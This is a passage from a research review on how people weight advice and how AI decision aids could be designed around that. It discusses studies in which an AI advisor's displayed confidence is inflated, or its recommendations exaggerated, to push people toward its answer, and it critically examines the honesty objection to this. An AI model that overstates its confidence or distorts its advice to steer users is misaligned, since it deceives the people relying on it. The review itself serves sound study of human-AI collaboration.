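Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information and less because they underrated the AI. If overconfidence is a bigger problem than distrust with AI advice, showing people evidence of their own mistakes will help more than showing them evidence of the model's accuracy.

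Discounting may also be a habit that makes sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that trusting the wrong person in everyday life can do them serious harm. On this view, discounting protects people against careless or dishonest advisors, including those that exaggerate.

### Reputation and distance

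People's beliefs about the advisor are the strongest known influence on how much weight they give the advice. Across the pooled samples, the weight averages 0.48 when researchers describe the advisor as good, 0.38 when the description is neutral, and 0.32 when they describe the advisor as poor. When the description is neutral, people also give more weight to advice on matters of opinion or forecasts (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Age, gender and national culture make no detectable difference, though few studies included children or older people.

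The distance between the advice and a person's first estimate is the important influence for exaggeration. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each person's first estimate by a fixed number of years. The table below gives the average weights for 76 participants, again grouped by how accurate their first estimates were. The shift is the weight multiplied by the distance.

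| Distance of the advice | Weight, more accurate half | Shift | Weight, less accurate half | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 years | 0.31 | 6 years | 0.38 | 7 years |
| About 43 years | 0.28 | 12 years | 0.34 | 15 years |
| About 72 years | 0.23 | 17 years | 0.30 | 22 years |

People gave distant advice less weight but still shifted their estimates further in response to it. When the distance quadrupled, the shift roughly tripled. Half of this advice pointed away from the true date, and people could only partly tell. The more accurate half of the participants weighted misleading advice at 0.18 to 0.29 and helpful advice at 0.27 to 0.33.

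People don't always give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate. In Yaniv's second experiment, which used real guesses by other students as the advice, the less accurate half of participants gave near advice a weight of 0.44 and distant advice a weight of 0.49. People who know they are guessing may have no reason to find any number implausible.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments that varied the distance more finely. People also gave less weight to advice very close to their own estimate, because they often saw no need to change it. Such advice mainly made them more confident. The shift itself kept growing with distance, although an older theory of attitude change predicts that it should shrink once a message becomes too extreme. *The Effect of Distance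 and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports the same pattern.

### Algorithms and language models

Researchers disagree about whether people discount algorithms more than human advisors. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

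People may expect a lot from algorithms and lose patience when they see them fail, which would help reconcile these results. That can't be the whole explanation, because Logg and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people still preferred a computer program's output after seeing the program err.

Four recent experiments with language models, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, fit the idea of high initial expectations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. The fifth discussion measured how much participants relied on the assistant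 after that experience.

When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave the helpful assistant no advantage. People relied heavily on the advice at first and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants followed the language model 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Discussion with the model also persuaded people much more than a short message stating its answer.

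These percentages count how often people ended up with the answer the assistant argued for, not how far they moved toward the advice, so they aren't comparable with a weight of 0.39. The researchers also chose hard questions. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little chance of catching a wrong argument. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that people will underuse a persuasive language model just because they underuse a stranger's estimate.

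People seem to care about an advisor's reasons as well as its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The first chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third argued from the person's main values but recommended the opposite option.

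Participants chose the third chatbot about 40% of the time when asked which one they would turn to for advice, more often than either of the others. This is some evidence against Amin and colleagues' assumption that disagreement always drives people away. But the experiment measured only which advisor people preferred, so it doesn't show that they follow such advice. The preference also weakened when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks. The share who wanted none of them rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting a chatbot act on their behalf.

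### Why the average weight is not enough

Suppose a loan officer's first estimate is 100 (in thousands of yuan), the best estimate is 130, and officers give advice an average weight of 0.3. If every officer moves 30% of the way to the advice, then honest advice of 130 leads to a final estimate of 109, which has a squared error of 21² = 441. Advice of 200 leads to a final estimate of 130, with no error.

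But the average would also be 0.3 if 30% of officers adopted the advice and 70% ignored it. Honest advice would then produce a squared error of 0 for the adopters and 30² = 900 for the others, an average of 630. Advice of 200 would not change the others' estimates but would make the adopters' estimates 70 too high, raising the average squared error to 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 4,900 = 2,100.

Soll and Larrick observed in 2009 that weights of advice tend to form three groups, corresponding to people keeping their own estimate, adopting the advice, or settling somewhere in between. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) builds on this observation with a two-stage model. The person first chooses one of the three responses and, if they compromise, then decides how far to move. Each stage can depend on different factors, such as how far the advice is from the person's own estimate.

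When the model was applied to data from three earlier studies, all three groups appeared in each. In the data of Logg and colleagues, the preference for algorithms came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's estimate outright, but those who compromised didn't move further towards it. The low weight of near advice in the data of Schultze and colleagues also came from the first stage, because people often declined it. Individuals differed considerably in how often they chose and how often they averaged.

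*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the same model to a larger dataset of more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

The best amount of exaggeration for any such mixture follows from a short derivation. Let t be the distance from the first estimate to the best estimate, and x the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone with weight w ends up with a squared error of (wx − t)². Averaged over people, this is

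x² · average(w²) − 2xt · average(w) + t²

which is smallest at

x = t · average(w) / average(w²)

If everyone has a weight of 0.3, the ratio is 0.3/0.09, or 3.33, and the best advice is 200. If everyone has a weight of 0 or 1, then w² equals w, the ratio is 1, and honest advice is best whatever the share of adopters. The designer therefore needs to know how much the weights vary as well as their average.

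If half the officers ignore the advice, 40% move halfway and 10% adopt it, the average weight is again 0.3, but the average of w² is 0.2. The best advice is therefore 100 + 30 × 1.5 = 145. The table gives the average squared error for each kind of behaviour.

| Advice | Everyone moves 30% | 30% adopt, 70% ignore | 10% adopt, 40% move halfway, 50% ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 441 | 630 | 540 |
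| 145 | 272 | 698 | 495 |
| 200 | 0 | 2,100 | 1,100 |

With the mixture, the best exaggeration reduces the error by only 8% compared with honest advice, while the exaggeration that suits uniform behaviour doubles the error. Half of the officers in this example ignore the advice, so nothing the advisor recommends can reduce their error. A designer unsure about the mixture has good reason to stay with 130.

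### People who use one weight for everything

Exaggerating recommendations looks most promising when a person gives every recommendation the same weight. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They asked people to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm that lacked some of their information. Participants tended to give the algorithm's advice a constant weight whether or not their own information was valuable, and this raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

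Suppose a shop manager usually guesses 20 units too low, while the algorithm gets ordinary demand right. Two products each have an ordinary demand of 100, but the manager knows that a promotion will add 60 units to the second. The manager guesses 80 for the first product and 140 for the second. The algorithm, which has no data on the promotion, predicts 100 for both. If the manager gives the algorithm's prediction a constant weight of 0.5, the final predictions are 90 and 120, while the true figures are 100 and 160. The manager follows the algorithm too little for the first product and too much for the second.

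No constant weight is right for both products, because a higher weight improves the first prediction and makes the second worse. The best approach is to start from the algorithm's figure and add only what the algorithm doesn't know, which gives 100 and 160. In another experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to do roughly this, and prediction error fell by 34%. Telling people which features the algorithm used, so that they could see what it was missing, cut the error by 25%.

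Exaggeration does worse than either of these remedies. The advisor has to double the distance between its recommendation and the manager's guess to offset a weight of 0.5. For the first product it would recommend 120, and the manager would arrive at 100, which is right. For the second it would recommend 60, and the manager would again arrive at 100, which is 60 too low because the exaggeration also cancels out what the manager knows about the promotion. With honest advice, the second error was only 40.

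People can have useful information that the model lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions didn't. An advisor should therefore aim to move a person all the way to its own prediction only if the person's first estimate contains nothing useful that the model lacks.

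### Would exaggerated advice keep working?

An advisor that exaggerates has to know each person's first estimate, so it cannot exaggerate when people see the advice before making one. It must also give different numbers to people whose first estimates differ. If one officer's first estimate is 100, a colleague's is 160, and both give the advice a weight of 0.3, the advisor would have to recommend 200 to the first and 60 to the second to bring both to 130. The advisor would lose its credibility if the two officers compared these recommendations.

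The distance effect makes exaggeration less efficient. Suppose the weight is 0.4/(1 + d/100), where d is the distance of the advice from the first estimate. The curve is invented, but its shape roughly matches what the experiments suggest for distant advice. Honest advice of 130 gets a weight of 0.31 and moves the officer from 100 to 109. Advice of 200 gets a weight of 0.2 and moves her to 120. To bring her to 130, the advisor would have to recommend 400, about three times the best estimate. The shift can never exceed 40, so if the best estimate were 145, no recommendation could move her that far.

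If people are instead more likely to reject advice outright when it is far from their first estimate, the advisor may do better by understating. Suppose officers either adopt or ignore the advice, and the probability of adoption is 0.6 − 0.01d, where d is the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Honest advice of 130 has a 30% chance of adoption and an average squared error of 630. Advice of 120 has a 40% chance, and the error is 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 100 = 580. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (Dove, Balestra and colleagues, 2020) describes the same dilemma for apps that give advice on routes or well-being, where the designer can offer the advice that works best for those who follow it or less effective advice that more people will adopt. So with the same first and best estimates, the most effective recommendation could be 120, 130, 145, 200 or 400, depending on how people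 respond.

People may also learn from an advisor's errors. If an officer first estimates 100, the advisor recommends 200, and she then sees that 130 was right, she has reason to conclude that the advisor is less accurate than she is. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. If the officer then ignores the advice, the squared error is 900, compared with 441 if the advice were honest and she gave it her original weight.

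She might instead judge the advisor by how well her own final decisions turn out, and look for the weight on its advice that works best. If the advice is honest, that weight is 1, and she would learn to stop discounting. If the advice always overshoots by the same factor, the best weight is the 0.3 she started with. Exaggeration could then persist, but only because it gives her good reason never to trust the advisor more.

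Without feedback, people learn none of this. Participants who never saw the right answers were no more wary of the assistant that was always wrong than of the one that was always right. Exaggerated advice would probably last longest in such settings. The designer doesn't see the right answers there either, and so has the least chance of finding out whether the exaggeration helps.

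## Changing the confidence that people are shown

The confidence shown beside a yes-or-no answer can be exaggerated, even though the answer itself cannot. A designer can therefore use an acceptance model to adjust the stated confidence without retraining the advisor or changing its answers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes how to do this when the designer can see the advisor's outputs but cannot change its internal workings.

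### Who reacts, and by how much

Their participants answered 32 two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale. The pointer's position showed both their answer and their confidence in it. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and participants could move the pointer again. The four tasks were choosing the period of a painting, choosing the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and judging someone's income from census details.

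| Task | Participants | Responses changed after advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 52.3% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 79 | 55.7% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 34.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 50 | 47.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

About half the time, people didn't move the pointer, so the acceptance model has two stages. The first predicts whether the person will move it, and the second predicts how far. Each stage is a small neural network with 12 inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and education.

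Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the first stage on people who were not in its training data. Its ROC-AUC was above 0.81, which means that, given one case where someone reacted and one where someone didn't, the model assigns the higher probability to the case with the reaction more than 81% of the time. Among people who reacted, the second stage explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved (R² = 0.73), which is a good fit for behaviour this variable.

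Reacting is broader than accepting, because it also includes becoming surer of the same answer. In the fitted model, people were most likely to react to advice that was confident and wrong. Most participants were right at first, so wrong advice usually contradicted them.

### Two numbers that change the display

The transformation works on log-odds. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The display then follows the rule

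shown log-odds = stretch × original log-odds + boost

A stretch of 1 and a boost of 0 leave the confidence unchanged. Neither number can be negative, so the recommended answer never changes. With a stretch of 1, a boost of 1 turns 0.6 into 0.80 and 0.8 into 0.92, and people never see a confidence below 0.73.

To choose the two numbers, Vodrahalli and colleagues ran every past case through the fitted acceptance model and calculated the expected log-loss of the person's final response:

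P(reacts) · loss(predicted new response) + (1 − P(reacts)) · loss(first response)

Gradient descent then adjusted the stretch and the boost to lower the total, while the networks that describe behaviour stayed fixed. The personal details matter only at this stage, because the resulting transformation is the same for everyone.

The best boost to the displayed confidence was large, so people saw fairly high confidence even for advice that was barely better than a coin toss. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice shown with low confidence is of little use to people.

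### When overstating helps and when it harms

In one of their theoretical examples, a person follows advice only if its confidence exceeds their own by more than 0.1. Suppose someone has a confidence of 0.65 in her answers and is right 65% of the time. She then ignores any advice with a confidence of 0.75 or less. A calibrated advisor has a confidence of 0.73 on 100 cases and 0.55 on another 100. The table keeps the stretch at 1 and varies the boost.

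| Boost | 0.73 appears as | 0.55 appears as | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 65 + 65 = 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 73 + 65 = 138 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 73 + 55 = 128 |

With a boost of 0.5, she starts to follow the more confident advice. Suppose she and the advisor disagree on 32 of those 100 cases, and the advisor is right on 20 of them. Following the advice corrects 20 wrong decisions and reverses 12 right ones. With a boost of 1, she also follows the less confident advice, which might correct 15 wrong decisions and reverse 25 right ones.

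In their version of this example, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the best display leaves confidence near 50% unchanged, for the same reason. But the transformation they fitted to real behaviour raised confidence near 50% too.

### Did it work on people?

According to the fitted acceptance model, the transformation should raise final accuracy by 1.9 points when the advice is right 79% of the time, by 0.7 points when it is right 75% of the time, and by 3.1 points when it is right 85% of the time. These figures come from the model used to choose the transformation, so they are not independent evidence.

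In an independent test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy rose more with the altered confidence on nearly all the tasks, and most on art and cities, where the advice was best. They then tested the transformation on 50 new people per task in the UK. Final accuracy there was 8.5 points higher with altered confidence on art and 1.7 points higher on cities.

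The difference in accuracy across both countries is significant (p = 0.009). The result for cities in the UK means little by itself, because two groups of about 25 people answering 32 questions each could easily differ by two points by chance.

Confidence in the correct answer also rose, with a far smaller p-value. But this measure adds a person's confidence when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong, so anyone who is right more often than not can raise their score just by moving the pointer towards the ends of the scale. Part of the gain may only show that exaggerated advice makes people overstate their own confidence.

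A smaller experiment with 100 people suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from making the advice look confident. Some participants saw art advice with the confidence marker always near the end of the scale, whatever the advisor's real confidence was. Because the groups started at different levels, Vodrahalli and colleagues compared people with similar first responses. In that comparison, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the fitted transformation, and 29.1 with the fixed marker. The fixed marker worked as well as the fitted transformation even though it carried no information about the advisor's confidence.

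### Why the setting favoured exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues used the average of earlier participants' answers as a stand-in for AI advice, and found it to be roughly calibrated. On every task, this advice was more accurate than the people who received it, by 5 points on sarcasm and 26 on art. When advice is better than the people receiving it, almost anything that makes them follow it more will help. That reasoning does not apply to a doctor who is better than her advisor. The study also included no experts.

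Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but they never found out which answers were right, so they could not notice the exaggeration. The acceptance model also treats their behaviour as fixed. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people repeatedly used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and they learned to correct for the bias in that confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* that confident mistakes undermine trust. Either effect would gradually reduce the gain.

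Understating the model's confidence works better for some purposes. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with a model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw confidence levels that were too low for the model's accuracy. When these participants later worked alone, their calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. A group that saw well-calibrated confidence, which was usually close to 0 or 1, did not improve on this measure. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group. People may therefore learn the wrong level of certainty for later work on their own from a display that gets them to follow good advice.

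### The honesty objection

An advisor that is right 73% of the time but shows 82% confidence gives the person false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues raise this objection themselves and agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user. They reply that they aren't proposing a method for practical use and only want to show why designers should model the people who receive advice.

They are less firm later in the paper, where they argue that the method could be used in practice if the model of behaviour is accurate enough. They also compare the altered number to a nudge. On this view, people don't fully absorb what a confidence of 0.7 implies, and seeing a higher number helps them do so.

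That defence would be reasonable if the higher number left people with the right belief about the advisor. But the objective depends only on their final responses, not on what they believe about the advice. People may also use the same number for other decisions. A doctor who sees 0.88 may skip a second test that she would have ordered at 0.73. And if the 32 disagreements in the worked case were patients, the inflated number would benefit 20 of them but lead to the wrong treatment for the other 12.

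The simplest honest alternative is to tell people how accurate the advisor is, but this may not be enough. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised people on whether the person in an image was over 21. Telling people about the AI's accuracy raised their stated belief in its "over 21" recommendations by 5.8 points, but they moved towards its recommendations about as much as people who weren't told.

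### Calibrating to the person's own confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that even calibrated confidence can mislead a rational person. The paper calls people rational if higher confidence, whether the advisor's or their own, never makes them less inclined to act.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 200 patients. The advisor gives a 0.6 probability of disease for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. It sometimes mistakes old scars for disease, and the doctor can often recognise these scars.

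| | Advisor shows 0.6 | Advisor shows 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 33 of 60 are ill (55%) | 4 of 20 are ill (20%) |
| Doctor is fairly sure of disease | 27 of 40 are ill (68%) | 76 of 80 are ill (95%) |

The advisor is calibrated, since 60 of the first 100 patients are ill and 80 of the second 100. But among the patients the doctor doubts, disease is more common at a confidence of 0.6 than at 0.8. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy would be to treat doubtful patients at 0.6 but not at 0.8, which would give 152 right decisions. A rational doctor would never do this, so the best she can do is treat only the patients she is fairly sure about, which gives 146.

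Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a display human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less common as the two confidences rise. The alignment error is the largest such drop, here 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. They prove that as this error shrinks, some rational way of using the advice comes closer to the best possible decisions.

One method is to calibrate the advisor separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The doctor first records how sure she is, and then sees 0.55, 0.20, 0.68 or 0.95. If she treats whenever the number is above one half, she makes all 152 right decisions. These numbers are truthful, and they carry more information than the originals. The method only works if the person judges first, and it needs enough past cases at every combination of the two confidences. The doctor could also count her doubt twice if she marks down the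 0.55 because of it, since that number already includes it.

The first, indirect evidence came from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people from a dataset published by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The cities task had the smallest alignment error (0.013) and was the only one where people with advice outperformed the advice alone. Among the other three tasks, a smaller error did not consistently go with better performance relative to the advice alone. Art had the second-smallest error (0.058), but people fell furthest short of the advice there, while census had the largest error (0.298) and almost no shortfall.

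They then ran an experiment with 703 people (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw an AI's calibrated confidence, and guessed again. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. The alignment error was 0.20 in the least aligned group and 0.06 in the group with no bias.

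Players whose first guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 points more often in the better-aligned groups. However, those players had also seen different cards. The researchers calculated that misalignment hardly lowered the accuracy a rational player could reach, so the theory doesn't explain most of this difference.

A cleaner comparison kept the least aligned group's cards and changed only the confidence shown, recalibrating it with data from 302 of the participants. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence of improvement was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer calibration, but the gain from this honest correction is small so far.

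### Showing less detail

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show the person only whether the advisor's score is above or below a cut-off, rather than the score itself. The person knows this rule, so nothing on the screen is false.

The person in the earlier example, who ignores advice at 0.75 or below, can make better decisions with less information. If there are also 100 cases where the advisor's confidence is 0.95, they can share a label with the 100 cases at 0.73, with the advisor's accuracy across both groups truthfully given as 84%. She then follows all of this advice and makes the same eight extra right decisions as with the boost of 0.5. A colleague who is 80% sure of her own answers, and follows advice only above 0.90, would make worse decisions after the change because she would ignore all the advice with the shared label, including the 0.95 advice she would otherwise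 have followed.

Under Dreyfuss and Hoong's assumptions, if a person misjudges the evidence, a designer who knows that person's own view of a case can always find a cut-off that works better than showing the full score. Designers rarely know that view. When they don't, the best cut-off is usually close to the score at which someone with no other information would switch from one decision to the other. This holds if a small shift in the cut-off would change only a few people's response to the label, and if those people's cases resemble the rest. The designer doesn't need to know which bias people have.

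The experiment tested this on 149 loan specialists in the US, with an average of 12 years of experience. Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, based on real applications with known outcomes, and earned 10 cents for every right decision. Because the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the theoretical cut-off was 50. The cut-offs at 30 and 70 were placebos.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
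|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The cut-off at 50 beat the full score by 4 points, or 2.9 after adjusting for which applications people saw. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with it. The other two cut-offs did no better than the full score, so hiding detail did not help by itself.

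But the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, and following its score on every application would have given 82%. Coarsening the score brought them closer to a decision that the AI could have made better alone. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant may need the exact score to weigh it against what she learned in the interview.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found the opposite in an online fact-checking experiment, where the best policy showed people the full prediction. The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and assumptions about how people respond, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

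The best cut-off may also vary between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that personal cut-offs would change the display for about 45% of the specialists and raise accuracy by 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment with 200 to 300 loan staff to test this. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, lists it as ongoing.

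Coarsening avoids false statements, but it works by hiding a number that would have led the person to decide differently. Some people want to see that number. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the 149 specialists choose, 69 asked for the full score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal with their own cut-off, and 35 for no AI at all.

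## Advice over a sequence of decisions

A doctor who treats a patient for months makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation she faces next. Even an advisor that can identify the best action for every situation may need to recommend a different one, because the best action may help only if the doctor also follows the next recommendation.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as how ill the patient is, and a set of actions, such as drug doses. For every state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state. These depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A discount factor slightly below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

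Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, add a person to this process. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what they usually do. The designer knows the usual practice from past decisions. Work on sequences generally calls θ the adherence level. (It has nothing to do with the adjustable parameters of a classifier, which share the symbol.)

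### A bold step that needs a second one

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes an old drug, which is worth 5. A new drug is worth 10 if she follows a later recommendation to halve the dose, but −20 if she keeps to the full dose, as she does with the old drug. A machine acting alone would choose the new drug and halve the dose.

Once the doctor has started the new drug, its average worth is

10θ − 20(1 − θ) = 30θ − 20

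This exceeds 5 only if θ is above 25/30, or about 0.83. She also follows the first recommendation only with probability θ, so recommending the new drug is worth

θ · (30θ − 20) + (1 − θ) · 5

With θ = 0.8, that is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2. Recommending the old drug is worth 5 for any θ, because she would prescribe it anyway. So recommending the plan that is best for a machine acting alone is worse than recommending the old drug, even for a doctor who follows four recommendations out of five.

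| θ | Recommend the new drug | Recommend the old drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

A doctor who follows about 40% of the advice gets the worst result, worse than both 5 and 10, because she starts the new drug fairly often and then usually fails to halve the dose.

This calculation assumes that doctors follow each recommendation with the same probability, independently of whether they followed earlier ones. Suppose instead that 80% of doctors follow every recommendation and 20% follow none. Average adherence is still 0.8, but recommending the new drug is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, because nobody starts it without finishing the plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove their results for adherence that varies independently from one step to the next, and list random adherence that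 persists over time as an open case. A designer therefore needs to know both how often people refuse recommendations and whether the same people keep refusing.

### Solving the process with the overrides included

Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the advisor can expect to achieve from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted average of V over the states that may follow. Then

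V(s) = the maximum over a of [ θ · Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, usual action) ]

The recommendation affects only the first term, so the best advice in each state is the action with the highest Q. θ affects this choice only because V includes the chance that the person will override later advice. For the new drug, Q is 30θ − 20 instead of the 10 that a machine would earn.

By the same reasoning, a designer can ignore θ when one decision doesn't affect the next. If a doctor sees unrelated patients one after another, for example, the best treatment for each patient is also the best advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that if usual practice already achieves the best possible total from some state, the advisor can recommend usual practice in that state whatever θ is.

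Standard methods can solve the problem once the designer builds a second Markov decision process in which the actions are recommendations. Recommending action a leads to the results of a with probability θ and to the results of usual practice with probability 1 − θ. Value iteration, for example, finds the best policy by starting with V at zero in every state and applying the formula above repeatedly until the values settle. Because this second process is an ordinary Markov decision process, it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

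Optimal advice is also piecewise constant in θ, which means that it changes only at certain adherence levels, if at all. A designer therefore only needs to know which range θ falls in. In the drug example, the advice changes once, at 0.83. With enough adherence, the machine's own plan is always the best advice. With very little, the best advice in each state is the action that would earn the most if the person then went back to their usual practice. For the first prescription, that action is the old drug.

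Advice chosen in this way never does worse than usual practice, and its value never falls as θ rises. Advice that assumes full adherence has neither guarantee. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the loss from such advice can be arbitrarily large for any θ between 0 and 1. In their example, the usual route leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The algorithm recommends a detour that gives an extra 0.1 on the way to the same state, but on the detour the person habitually turns off towards a state that gives a reward of −1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual route is worth 0.50 and the detour is worth 0.55 if followed fully, but a person who follows half of the advice gets only 0.28. The detour is better advice only if θ is above 0.95. (The paper also gives a formula that puts this threshold at 0.90, but the formula conflicts with the paper's expression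 for the total reward.) As the discount factor approaches 1, the endless losses count for more, and the gap between the usual route and the partly followed detour grows without limit.

A person's habits can also improve the result of a mediocre plan. If the habit on the detour leads to a state with a much higher reward than the planned one, following half of the advice is worth 0.78, more than following all or none of it. This can happen only when neither the algorithm's plan nor the usual practice is optimal.

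### How large the loss is in two standard problems

The proof uses a process built to make the loss large, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also ran simulations on two problems from earlier research. In the first, a machine wears out through eight conditions, and at each step an operator either repairs it or waits. If the operator always follows the advice, the best policy is to start repairs at the fifth condition. If the operator's habit is to always wait, this policy is also the best advice when θ is at least 0.88. At lower values of θ, recommending it loses up to 13.3% of what better advice would earn. If the operator usually waits until the machine breaks and then repairs it, the loss is at most 0.5% when θ is above 0.35 and at most 4.0% below that.

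In the second problem, a patient's condition has five levels of severity, plus death. Higher doses are more invasive and earn a smaller reward, but they make death less likely. If doctors always follow the advice, the best policy is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. The table shows how well this policy works as advice to doctors with different habits.

| Usual practice | Still the best advice if θ is at least | Largest loss |
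|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Always a high dose | 0.20 | close to 0% |

The structure of the drug example would explain this pattern. A low dose for a mildly ill patient is a good plan if the doctor raises the dose when the patient gets worse. A doctor in the habit of giving low doses often won't raise it, while one in the habit of giving high doses will give the sicker patient a high dose anyway.

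The simulations involved no people, and the largest losses come from the least favourable θ. But low adherence does occur in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time. They suggest that designers test their algorithms at different adherence levels before deployment, which takes little extra work once they have a model of the process.

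### When some advice is easier to accept

Doctors may override an algorithm more often when a patient is in a critical condition. To account for this, the method gives each state its own θ and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

Adherence may also depend on the recommendation itself, since people may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. The best advice is then the action with the highest value of

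θ(s, a) · [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, usual action) ]

which is the probability of acceptance multiplied by the gain over usual practice. If the best action would gain 10 but the doctor accepts it 30% of the time, recommending it is worth 3. A second-best action that gains 6 and has a 70% chance of acceptance is worth 4.2. *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015) had already argued for deliberately giving second-best advice in such cases. The advisor has to weigh acceptance in this way even if the person makes only one decision.

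Other researchers look for advice that people will find easy to follow. The algorithm in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* uses records of past decisions to pick a short tip that should improve people's results. Players of a virtual kitchen game did better with its tips than without them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that such work assumes people will follow simple advice perfectly.

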